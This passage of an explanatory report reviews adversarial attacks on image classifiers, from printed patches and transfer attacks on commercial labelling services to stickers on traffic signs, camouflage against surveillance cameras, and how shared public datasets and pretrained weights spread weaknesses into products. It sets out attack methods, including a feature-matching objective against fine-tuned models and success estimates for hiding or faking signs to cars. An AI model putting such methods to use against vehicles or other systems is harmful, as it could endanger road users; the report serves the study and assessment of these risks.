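Doan and colleagues also printed the flower patches and filmed them with an iPhone indoors and outdoors, from different angles and distances. The networks gave the target label in more than 90% of frames, even though the search had not simulated camera effects or printer errors. They attribute this to the patches looking natural and having been made to work on many different pictures. The patches' large size probably also helped. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

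### How much of the effect comes from covering the picture

Any patch hides part of the picture, and classifiers make mistakes even without one. To separate these effects from the attack, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 plain patches of random colours and 256 ordinary flowers into the same corner, covering about 20% of each picture. The first three columns of figures count every wrong answer. The last column gives the results for the computed flowers, measured by targeted success on every dataset except GTSRB.

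| Dataset | No patch | Random colours | Random flowers | Computed flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 90.1% |
| GTSRB | 3.2% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 95.8% (any wrong class) |
| PubFig | 5.3% | 12.9% | 6.0% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 pictures | 21.1% | 24.9% | 30.5% | 95.1% |

Covering the corner can't explain the computed flowers' results. On ImageNet, an ordinary flower raised the error rate by about nine percentage points, and those errors could be any of 999 wrong labels. The computed flower made the classifier output one chosen label almost every time.

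The controls matter more for transfer, because Doan and colleagues tested transfer only with untargeted attacks. They computed a flower on each of six ImageNet networks and tried it on the other five, using 100 pictures. The table shows the flowers that transferred least and most, next to the error rate implied by each network's published accuracy.

| Network under attack | Errors with no patch | Errors with SqueezeNet's flower | Errors with WideResNet50's flower |
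|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 21.5% | 36% | 97% (its own) |
| Inception v3 | 22.6% | 42% | 77% |
| ResNet18 | 30.2% | 51% | 67% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.9% | 99% (its own) | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 28.4% | 47% | 78% |
| MnasNet | 26.5% | 48% | 63% |

WideResNet50's 36% error rate with SqueezeNet's flower is weak evidence of transfer. WideResNet50 already gets more than a fifth of pictures wrong, and ordinary flowers caused errors on 24.6% of the 100 pictures in the control test and 30.5% of the 1,000. The 36% also has a standard error of about five percentage points because it comes from only 100 pictures. WideResNet50's flower is much stronger evidence because it caused errors on 63% to 78% of pictures on the other networks, far above their usual error rates.

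Doan and colleagues conclude that flowers from more accurate networks transfer better. Their results broadly fit this conclusion, but they come from one flower per network. The paper gives no random-flower results for the other five networks, so it is uncertain how much covering the corner contributed to the results for those networks. As in the test of universal perturbations, all six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the results cover only transfer between architectures. The 94.21% figure is for a white-box attack and does not measure transfer.

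Plain patches can be harder to outperform when they cover the object itself. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a similar generator search that Hu and colleagues designed to fool object detectors. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026), D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues used that method to make patches from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They attached the printed patches to a stop sign in front of a small research vehicle and compared them with white and black squares of the same size.

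At 0.3 metres, the largest patches filled about 14% of the camera's picture. The detector's confidence in the stop sign started at 0.78, and the computed patches of this size lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. The white square lowered it by 0.27 and the black one by 0.23, so most of the drop came from covering the sign. At 0.6 metres, the large black square lowered confidence more than all three computed patches did, and at 0.9 metres no computed patch of that size lowered it by more than 0.013. D'Urso and colleagues had computed the patches on a larger version of the detector than the one in the vehicle, so imperfect transfer may also have weakened them.

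## What attacks have achieved against products in use

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had trained or downloaded. Products are harder to study, partly because the classifier is often one part of a larger system. Researchers have tested far fewer products than laboratory models, and attacks on products have usually succeeded less often.

### Image-labelling services

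In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and altered each in 180 ways, varying the surrogate model, its training and the attack algorithm. They computed all 36,000 altered pictures without querying the services.

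Success was hard to define because the services return several labels at once, drawn from much longer lists than ImageNet's. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the correct labels for each class and ignored any returned label below a confidence threshold. They counted a picture as misclassified if none of the remaining labels was correct. It counted as matched if a remaining label fitted the wrong class the surrogate gave.

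The first two columns are averages over all settings that used ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random patterns.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong class | Misclassified with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

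The average attack thus failed on more than three quarters of the pictures, a much weaker result than Liu and colleagues reported for Clarifai. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services, because the results depend on the ten classes, the hand-made lists and the thresholds. The thresholds were 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for the other two services. The rates also include any mistakes the services would have made on the unaltered photographs.

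The researchers made the random patterns by raising or lowering every pixel value by a tenth of the range from black to white. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture, stopping when one fooled the surrogate. These patterns used no gradients, yet they beat the average computed attack on every service. Across the computed attacks, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and the misclassification rate had a correlation of more than 0.8. Some of the apparent transfer is therefore probably just damage to the picture. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attacks, though, because their average includes methods that minimize the change, such as DeepFool, and these transferred worst.

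FGSM's misclassification rate was about seven percentage points higher than PGD's, which suggests that PGD's extra steps mostly fitted the perturbation to the surrogate. Starting from a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. If pretraining had simply made the surrogates more like the services' models, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues could not test whether shared training pictures helped, because they did not know what data the companies had used.

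They also altered 200 portraits and sent them to the three services that guessed a person's gender. Average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the subject's gender. All these results date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the companies' current models.

### Traffic signs and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system, which it presents as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. One car is a small sample, and in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues found only two earlier studies that tested printed patches or posters on commercial vehicles, each on a single vehicle model.

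Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars, which they do not identify, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, which made five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing, the researchers tried stickers designed to hide the sign from the car, made with three published methods and two surrogate detectors. The methods were SIB, FTE and RP2, the last of which came from Eykholt's group. The surrogates were trained on COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes, for stop signs and on ARTS, a public road-sign dataset, for speed limit signs. The carmakers' own training data are unknown.

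The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations three times, driving at 5 mph across the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign on all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the methods' inventors tested transfer between research models.

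RP2 and SIB each succeeded once, both times against the same car's stop-sign recognition. That car read speed limit signs correctly in every test. Results in the original papers poorly predicted results on the road. FTE had transferred 89.8% of the time and had fooled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet it was one of the two attacks that worked. Wang and colleagues reported both successes to the car's manufacturer.

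Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. An attack that succeeds on half of all runs would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this seems too high because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them. They also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so the tests don't show how any car would have braked or steered.

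### How a car's memory changes an attack

The researchers then found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after the signs were gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. All three cars displayed the speed limit once they had passed the spot, as if the sign were still there. The only one of the three that could also recognise stop signs kept a stop sign on its display until it had driven past. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

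This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car needs one second to store a sign, and the sign is in view for five seconds. A sticker that hides the sign with a probability of 50% in each second has to work in all five, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A fake sign that the car detects with a probability of 50% in each second has to work only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. In general, if the attack succeeds with probabilities f₁, f₂, …, fₘ in m successive periods, the overall success rates are

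hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

The number of periods, m, is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it needs to store a sign.

Most earlier papers averaged an attack's success over many video frames, which can conceal a short stretch of road where the attack fails. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs for all three attack methods, photographed them from up to 30 metres away and tested the photographs on the models used to compute the attacks. They then estimated how often each attack would hide the sign from a car that remembers signs it has detected.

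| Method | Average success over all distances | Success at the worst distance | Estimated success against a car with a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5 to 10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5 to 10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15 to 20 m) | 5.2% |

The estimates multiply the probabilities as if each period were independent, but a sticker that works in one second probably works in the next, when the view has hardly changed. That would make hiding easier than the formula suggests. The researchers also averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, although their experiments established only that one second was enough. Shorter times mean more periods and a lower estimate.

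For the same reason, the slow driving in the car park probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under four seconds at 30 mph. The success rate on a real road could therefore be higher than 6.67%.

Poor transfer from the surrogates must account for some of the attacks' failures, because memory of signs can't explain them all. The one car without such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that was vulnerable to two attacks had it.

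Attacks that make a fake sign appear may be more dangerous than attacks that hide a real one. Wang and colleagues tested SIB on six research models that had not been used to compute it, and estimated success rates of 64.2% for making a sign appear and 12.4% for hiding one. They did not test fake signs on the four cars.

### Light, shadows and stripes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many ways to mislead a vehicle besides printed stickers. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, patches that reflect light back to its source were inconspicuous by day but changed how a system read a sign when headlights shone on them at night. A third used flickering LEDs. Many cameras record a picture line by line, so a flicker too fast for people to notice can leave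 stripes across the sign in the picture.

Other attacks in the survey affect different parts of the vehicle. Patches that look like dirt on the road shifted a system's estimate of the lane, and posters on the road surface made detectors report objects that did not exist. Detection models using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, mistook small 3D-printed shapes for vehicles. The survey shows that an attacker could use many kinds of input, but much of the evidence comes from research models. For example, one camouflage pattern for cars fooled detectors in a driving simulator.

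Some systems estimate distance with a pair of cameras. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance to the point is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.2 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means the point is 10 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 25 pixels and put the object at 8 metres, or measure 15 pixels and put it at 13.3 metres.

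Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, showed that repeated patterns cause distance errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers worked in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's test site. The announcement gives no success rates and names no commercial product.

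Rampazzi points out that an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The weakness comes from matching two pictures, so systems can have it without sharing any training data. When one pattern misleads several products, a common dataset is therefore not necessarily the reason.

### Camouflage against surveillance cameras

In 2026, several people outside universities tried to hide from automated cameras. Many of their efforts involved number plate readers made by Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Flock has more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies as customers, according to company figures in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

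Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, developed printed patterns under the name noRecognition. For a public test at the Def Con security conference in August 2026, he and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera filmed the car but its software logged nothing, even though the number plate was uncovered. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told a reporter (quoted in TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, 2026). He said the wheels had been difficult.

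The only evidence for this result is Swearingen's own account of a test on one car. Cluley does not mention a run with the same car unwrapped, and without one it is impossible to tell how much the pattern contributed. If a camera missed one ordinary car in ten, it would have a 10% chance of missing a single pass even without the pattern. Repeated passes with and without the pattern would show whether it made a difference. Cluley's account does not include a reply from Flock.

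Swearingen's digital tests were far more extensive. He ran about 31 million and said he had defeated all 11 detectors he tried, including software linked to Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. But he defeated them one at a time, and he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he was still looking for a single pattern that works across many models. Someone walking through a city would need such a pattern because the cameras along the way may run different software.

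Accounts of the 11 detectors also conflict. TechSpot describes them as open-source, while hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an admiring description of the project, says that some came from cameras already in use. If TechSpot is right, the digital tests reveal little about the companies' finished products. Neither Cluley nor Fast Company Middle East identifies the datasets used to train the detectors, so these results can't show whether shared data made any of them vulnerable. Outsiders can't easily check the strongest patterns, because Swearingen keeps them private to stop camera companies from training on them. He also has a financial interest in the project, since his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing and stickers sought $5,000 and raised more than $40,000.

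The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes to confuse YOLO, a popular family of open-source detectors. He changed the pattern step by step, checking YOLO's confidence score for "person" as he went. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching a demonstration on Weckert's own camera. The box labelled "PERSON" vanished when Weckert held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away.

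Koebler saw how the detector responded with and without the shirt, and his observation is independent evidence that the shirt works on that camera. But the demonstration was informal, with no count of how often the shirt worked from different distances or angles. Weckert does not claim that it works on the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station, because the police have not disclosed their software. He also plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, so he evidently doesn't expect one design to last.

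Wang and colleagues used the standard version of YOLOv5, which was trained on COCO, as a surrogate. Koebler doesn't specify which version Weckert used or what it was trained on. Even if it was trained on COCO, a test on one detector could not show whether others trained on the same pictures share the weakness.

### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Most people who want to defeat an image recognition system may have easier options than searching for patterns by computer, as Swearingen and Weckert did. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers have concentrated on sophisticated attacks while criminals get by with simple ones. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, but only 20% included experiments on real machine learning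 systems.

Apruzzese and colleagues' main evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company used several image classifiers to catch such pages by their logos and layout. In July 2022, its system examined hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these cases until they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade the classifiers.

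The tricks were crude, and some pages used several. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. None of these techniques requires computing a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how any particular page was made.

The study's conclusion is also limited because it looked only at pages the system was uncertain about. A well-computed perturbation could make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the system would have let that page through without referring it to anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that computed perturbations are rare.

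Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. In August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". These low counts fit their argument, but a successful attacker has no reason to file a report, and the victim may never notice the attack. A keyword search would also miss incidents described in other words.

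The design of real systems gives attackers another reason to avoid complicated methods. At Facebook, a classifier that judges a post's content is the last of four layers of defence against spam. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different pictures may be blocked as a bot before learning anything about the classifier. Facebook doesn't tell users which layer blocked them, so an attacker learns much less from being blocked than from the answers that query attacks rely on.

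Query counts can also be a poor measure of the work an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to disguise phishing pages from seven detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant needed 608. But the winning team had two people and finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished after 12. The contestants edited the pages' code, not images, though the same distinction between queries and labour would apply to an attack on an image service.

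Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing an adversarial example. That cost may have fallen since 2022. Swearingen developed his patterns at home, using AI to build and train the model that generates them.

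Even so, simple methods remained common among Flock's opponents in 2026. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes attempts ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. OPB reports that some people vandalised the cameras, and that one man blocked his local camera by holding up a sign on a rake. His method stops the camera from recording passing cars, whatever software it runs, but only while he stands there.

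## How a few public image datasets reach commercial systems

The companies behind these cars, cameras and image services mostly don't disclose which pictures they used for training. But most of the steps between dataset and product happen in public, so it is easier to trace how a dataset gets into products than to count the products that use it.

### From an ImageNet photograph to a shop's app

ImageNet's researchers began with WordNet, a database that groups words into concepts. For each concept, they compiled a list of pictures on the web, and people checked and labelled them. The project doesn't own the copyright in the photographs, as it explains on its website. The full collection has more than 14 million images, but the much smaller standard version is the most widely used.

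Someone then trains a network, such as ResNet-50, on that version and saves the resulting weights to a file. Keras and PyTorch, two popular libraries for neural networks, include such weights, so the developer of the shop's product-recognition app can load them with a line or two of code before fine-tuning. The finished app contains no ImageNet pictures or class names, but most of its weights began as values learned from ImageNet.

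The weights of models trained on ImageNet usually come with a different licence from the photographs. According to ImageNet's *Download* page, researchers may use the photographs only for non-commercial research and education, and the terms also bind a researcher's employer if it is a business. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found nine GitHub repositories that offered ImageNet-trained models under commercial licences. They quote a Keras representative, who said that weights generally don't inherit the dataset's licence, and a PyTorch representative, who said the project had no answer it could publish. Peng and colleagues see a possible loophole, because a company that trained a commercial model on the photographs would fairly clearly break the terms, but downloading the weights has much the same effect.

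Corrections to a dataset don't automatically reach the systems built on it. If ImageNet's maintainers fixed a wrong label, the published weights wouldn't change until someone retrained the network, and the app wouldn't change until the shop's developer downloaded the new weights and repeated the fine-tuning.

### Other routes into a product

A company can also train a network from scratch on public pictures, perhaps mixed with its own. Lohn (2021) writes in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that developers tend to start with ImageNet and add only what their application needs. He does not say how many do this. Two companies that each train from scratch on ImageNet share training pictures but not weights.

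Other developers use a dataset derived from an older one. Peng and colleagues traced 41 derivatives of three datasets of faces and people, counting both new datasets and families of pretrained models. Of these, 21 made a new application possible, including one that added masks to photographs of faces during the COVID-19 pandemic. Seven added labels such as gender or race, and five removed wrong or unclear pictures. A derivative can also include the output of a commercial product. *Origins and Endpoints* (Harvey, 2021) describes how researchers sent faces from Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset to a commercial service, Face++, and used its estimates of race to sort 12,000 people into four groups. A developer who downloads the sorted faces may never see the original dataset's licence.

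Image encoders such as CLIP are a newer route into commercial systems. The developer of a chat model can freeze the weights of CLIP's image network and train a small layer that converts its output into a form the language model accepts. Products built on the original CLIP share a public model, but OpenAI has not published the pictures used to train it. OpenCLIP, an open counterpart, uses public data from the non-profit LAION.

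### Sizes, sources and licences

The table lists the main datasets. The sizes come from Harvey for the face datasets and DukeMTMC, Harvey and LaPlace (2021) for COCO, and LAION (2023) for LAION-5B. The figures for street scenes come from Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the pictures | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard version) | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images | The web | Non-commercial research and education |
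| COCO | 328,000 images of everyday scenes | Flickr | Labels free to reuse with credit; photographs under their own licences |
| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | Streets in 50 cities | Non-commercial |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | News photographs | No licence |
| MegaFace | About 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people | Flickr | Creative Commons, mostly non-commercial |
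| MS-Celeb-1M | 10 million images of 100,000 people | The web | Non-commercial research; withdrawn in 2019 |
| DukeMTMC | Over 2 million video frames of about 2,000 students | Eight cameras at Duke University | Non-commercial; withdrawn in 2019 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion links with captions | Common Crawl, an index of the web | Withdrawn in 2023; reissued under the Apache 2.0 licence |

GTSRB, the road-sign benchmark that Eykholt's and Doan's groups attacked, is much smaller than most of these datasets. It has 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes, and its organisers built it for a competition in 2011.

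A single licence rarely determines what a company may do with a dataset. COCO's creators license their labels for almost any use, but they don't own the photographs. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the licence categories for individual COCO pictures, and three of those categories are non-commercial. The carmaker Daimler helped create Cityscapes, according to the dataset's licence agreement, but other companies may use it only for non-commercial purposes.

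LAION distributes links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Two companies that do this a year apart can get different pictures, because some links will have stopped working and whoever controls an address can change the picture there.

### How far research depends on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is, with data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in their sample of 26,535 papers.

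Koch and colleagues also wanted to know how unevenly researchers working on the same task, such as face recognition, spread their attention. They used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, and n is the number of datasets, the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

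G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2(n − 1) Σᵢ xᵢ)

For example, suppose researchers use one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each. The differences add up to 480 and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so G is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

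Datasets also spread to tasks their creators didn't have in mind. In more than half of computer vision communities, researchers used a dataset from another task at least 71.9% of the time. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used datasets created for that task.

These counts end in June 2021, before LAION released its datasets, and they include papers that only test a model on a dataset, which does not change the model's weights. Researchers' reliance on a few datasets probably carries over to published weights, since researchers train many of the models that companies download, but Koch and colleagues did not measure this.

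### What is known about products

There is much less evidence about products. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 18 had licences allowing commercial use, even though Microsoft had released the pictures only for non-commercial research. They also read 14 online posts asking whether it was legal to use models trained on non-commercial data. One reply said that almost everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Another said it would be hard to prove that a company had pretrained its model on ImageNet.

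Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative and anecdotal. It is good evidence that companies can easily obtain the weights and that some developers consider the practice common, but it doesn't show how many products contain the weights.

Commercial interest in LFW is better documented. Three of the 38 results that appeared on the dataset's website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 after 2016. But LFW is mainly used for testing, so a company that advertises a high score on it may have trained its product on entirely different faces.

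Harvey inferred who had used a dataset from research papers, checking by hand whether the researchers would have needed to download the pictures. He found MegaFace in papers with authors linked to Amazon, Google, Samsung and Tencent, among others. He also cites a public records request by the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, which revealed that MegaFace's users included the Turkish police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the founder of Clearview AI. These users evidently had the dataset, but a research paper or a download record doesn't show that the pictures went into a product. Harvey's method also misses companies that used only pretrained models, because he excluded papers that did the same.

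The largest companies may have the least need for public face datasets. Harvey cites reports that Google had a private collection of more than 200 million images of 8 million people, and that Facebook had one of 500 million images of 10 million people. A start-up without such a collection is more likely to depend on public data or on model weights that someone else trained on it.

Lohn looked at dependence more broadly and sorted the shared resources into datasets, pretrained models and software libraries. His figures cover only the libraries. In early March 2021, monthly downloads from PyPI, the main source of add-on software for the Python programming language, were about 4.0 million for TensorFlow, 1.6 million for scikit-learn and 1.4 million for Keras. His figure for PyTorch, 15,798, is surely far too low. PyPI distributes that library as "torch", and Lohn probably counted a different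 package. Automated systems also download the same library repeatedly, so even the accurate figures don't give the number of developers or products.

Products that share no training data can still share a weakness if they depend on the same libraries. Most major machine learning libraries rely on NumPy, a numerical computing package in which researchers found a severe security flaw in 2019. Lohn also describes a flaw in the way some libraries shrink pictures before classifying them. An attacker can place pixels so that a person sees a university campus in the full-size picture, while the classifier receives a 299 × 299 picture of a triceratops. The attack exploits the code that prepares the picture, so it doesn't depend on which dataset the classifier learned from.

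Lohn concludes that a developer has practically no way to find out who shaped every component of a system. However, he illustrates the chain of suppliers with a hypothetical language model and doesn't trace any product back to its datasets.

### Why withdrawn data stays in use

Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M and the researchers behind DukeMTMC took down their dataset in April 2019, after critics objected to the collection of people's pictures without consent. Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. Among those published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the samples were representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

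Copies explain much of this. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives, and five derived datasets still contained its images. Twenty of the 21 repositories with pretrained models were also still online. Peng and colleagues found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but researchers mostly used versions derived from it. An earlier count by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found that at least 116 of 135 papers using DukeMTMC data had taken it from a derived dataset.

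Neither Microsoft nor DukeMTMC's creators plainly told people to stop using the data when they withdrew their datasets. Microsoft said only that its "research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised but did not put an explanation on the dataset's website. According to Harvey, a Microsoft researcher still used MS-Celeb-1M in a paper from November 2019.

Both datasets were taken down for ethical reasons. Companies might react faster to a security flaw that endangered their own products, but they would first have to know they were using the data, and the same copies and derivatives would still be in circulation.

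LAION withdrew its dataset more openly. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that LAION-5B linked to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day the findings came out, and asked users to delete or clean their copies. Child protection organisations then supplied about 16 million digital fingerprints of illegal images and their web addresses. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had already computed for its own entries, so nobody had to open the images.

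LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and reissued the dataset in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. It urged laboratories to switch to the new version or to compare it with their old copy and delete any entries missing from the new one. The new version also omits tens of millions of other entries, so nobody can identify the illegal ones by comparing the two. LAION could not enforce its request because it had no control over pictures that others had already downloaded.

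The new list also did not change any existing model. Stanford's researchers had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION data, as the most popular model for making explicit pictures. It remained easy to download until the company Runway removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Users who already had the weights could presumably keep them. A published image classifier would outlast its dataset in the same way.

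### Label errors that models reproduce

Some faults stay in a dataset for years because nobody looks for them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, and showed each flagged example to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

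In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 pictures, the program flagged 5,440 labels and the reviewers rejected 2,916, or 5.8% of the set. A majority of reviewers preferred the program's suggested label for 1,428 of the rejected labels and thought both labels were right for another 597. The rest of the pictures fitted neither label or produced no majority, so the 5.8% includes pictures with no single clear answer. Nobody reviewed the pictures that the program didn't flag, so there may be more errors among them.

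*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes how researchers and ecologists checked 13,450 validation images from 269 classes, mostly of wild animals. They found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90% were.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The networks had not trained on these pictures, so they had probably learned the same mistakes from similar errors in the training set. If so, the dataset's errors passed into the networks' weights, although a shared labelling mistake is different from a shared weakness to perturbations.

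## Whether shared data gives different products the same weaknesses

In a 2021 commentary on Doan and colleagues' flower patches, the technology writer Martin Anderson argued that companies' reliance on the same few image datasets could create a lasting security problem. Products trained on the same pictures or built from the same starting weights learn overlapping features, so a perturbation that exploits those features in one product will tend to work on others. Fine-tuning and new architectures leave the weakness in place, so one attack could work against many products for years.

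Each step of the argument is plausible, but the flower patches can't establish the whole of it, because all six networks in Doan and colleagues' transfer tests had been trained on ImageNet and there was no comparison without shared data. A fair test would vary only what two models have in common, and would test shared weights and shared pictures separately. The evidence that shared weights give models the same weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that shared pictures do.

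### Copying a teacher's layers

Suppose the developer of the shop's app freezes the layers copied from ResNet-50 and trains only a new last layer, which receives just 2,048 numbers for each picture. If an attacker alters a photograph of a mug until the copied layers produce the same 2,048 numbers as they do for a photograph of a kettle, the app must give both pictures the same label. The attacker can work out the alteration on a downloaded copy of ResNet-50, without knowing the new layer's weights.

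Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, turned this idea into an attack. Let Tₖ(x) be the list of values that layer k of the teacher produces for picture x. Given a source picture xₛ and a target picture xₜ, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

‖Tₖ(x′) − Tₖ(xₜ)‖, subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

Here ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, d measures how different the altered picture looks from the source, and P is the budget. A small change rarely produces an exact match, but a close one is usually enough. For example, a layer might have the values (0, 4, 1) for the mug and (2, 0, 5) for the kettle, which are a distance of 6 apart. If the attacker alters the mug picture so that its values become (1.9, 0.2, 4.8), the distance falls to 0.3, and the layers above will probably treat it as a kettle.

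The researchers measured d with DSSIM, which approximates how different two pictures look to a person. They chose it because limiting the ℓ2 norm of the change left "tattoo-like" marks on faces. They then attacked four student models, using 1,000 random pairs of source and target pictures for the targeted attacks.

| Student's task | Teacher | Layers frozen | Labelled as the target | Any wrong label |
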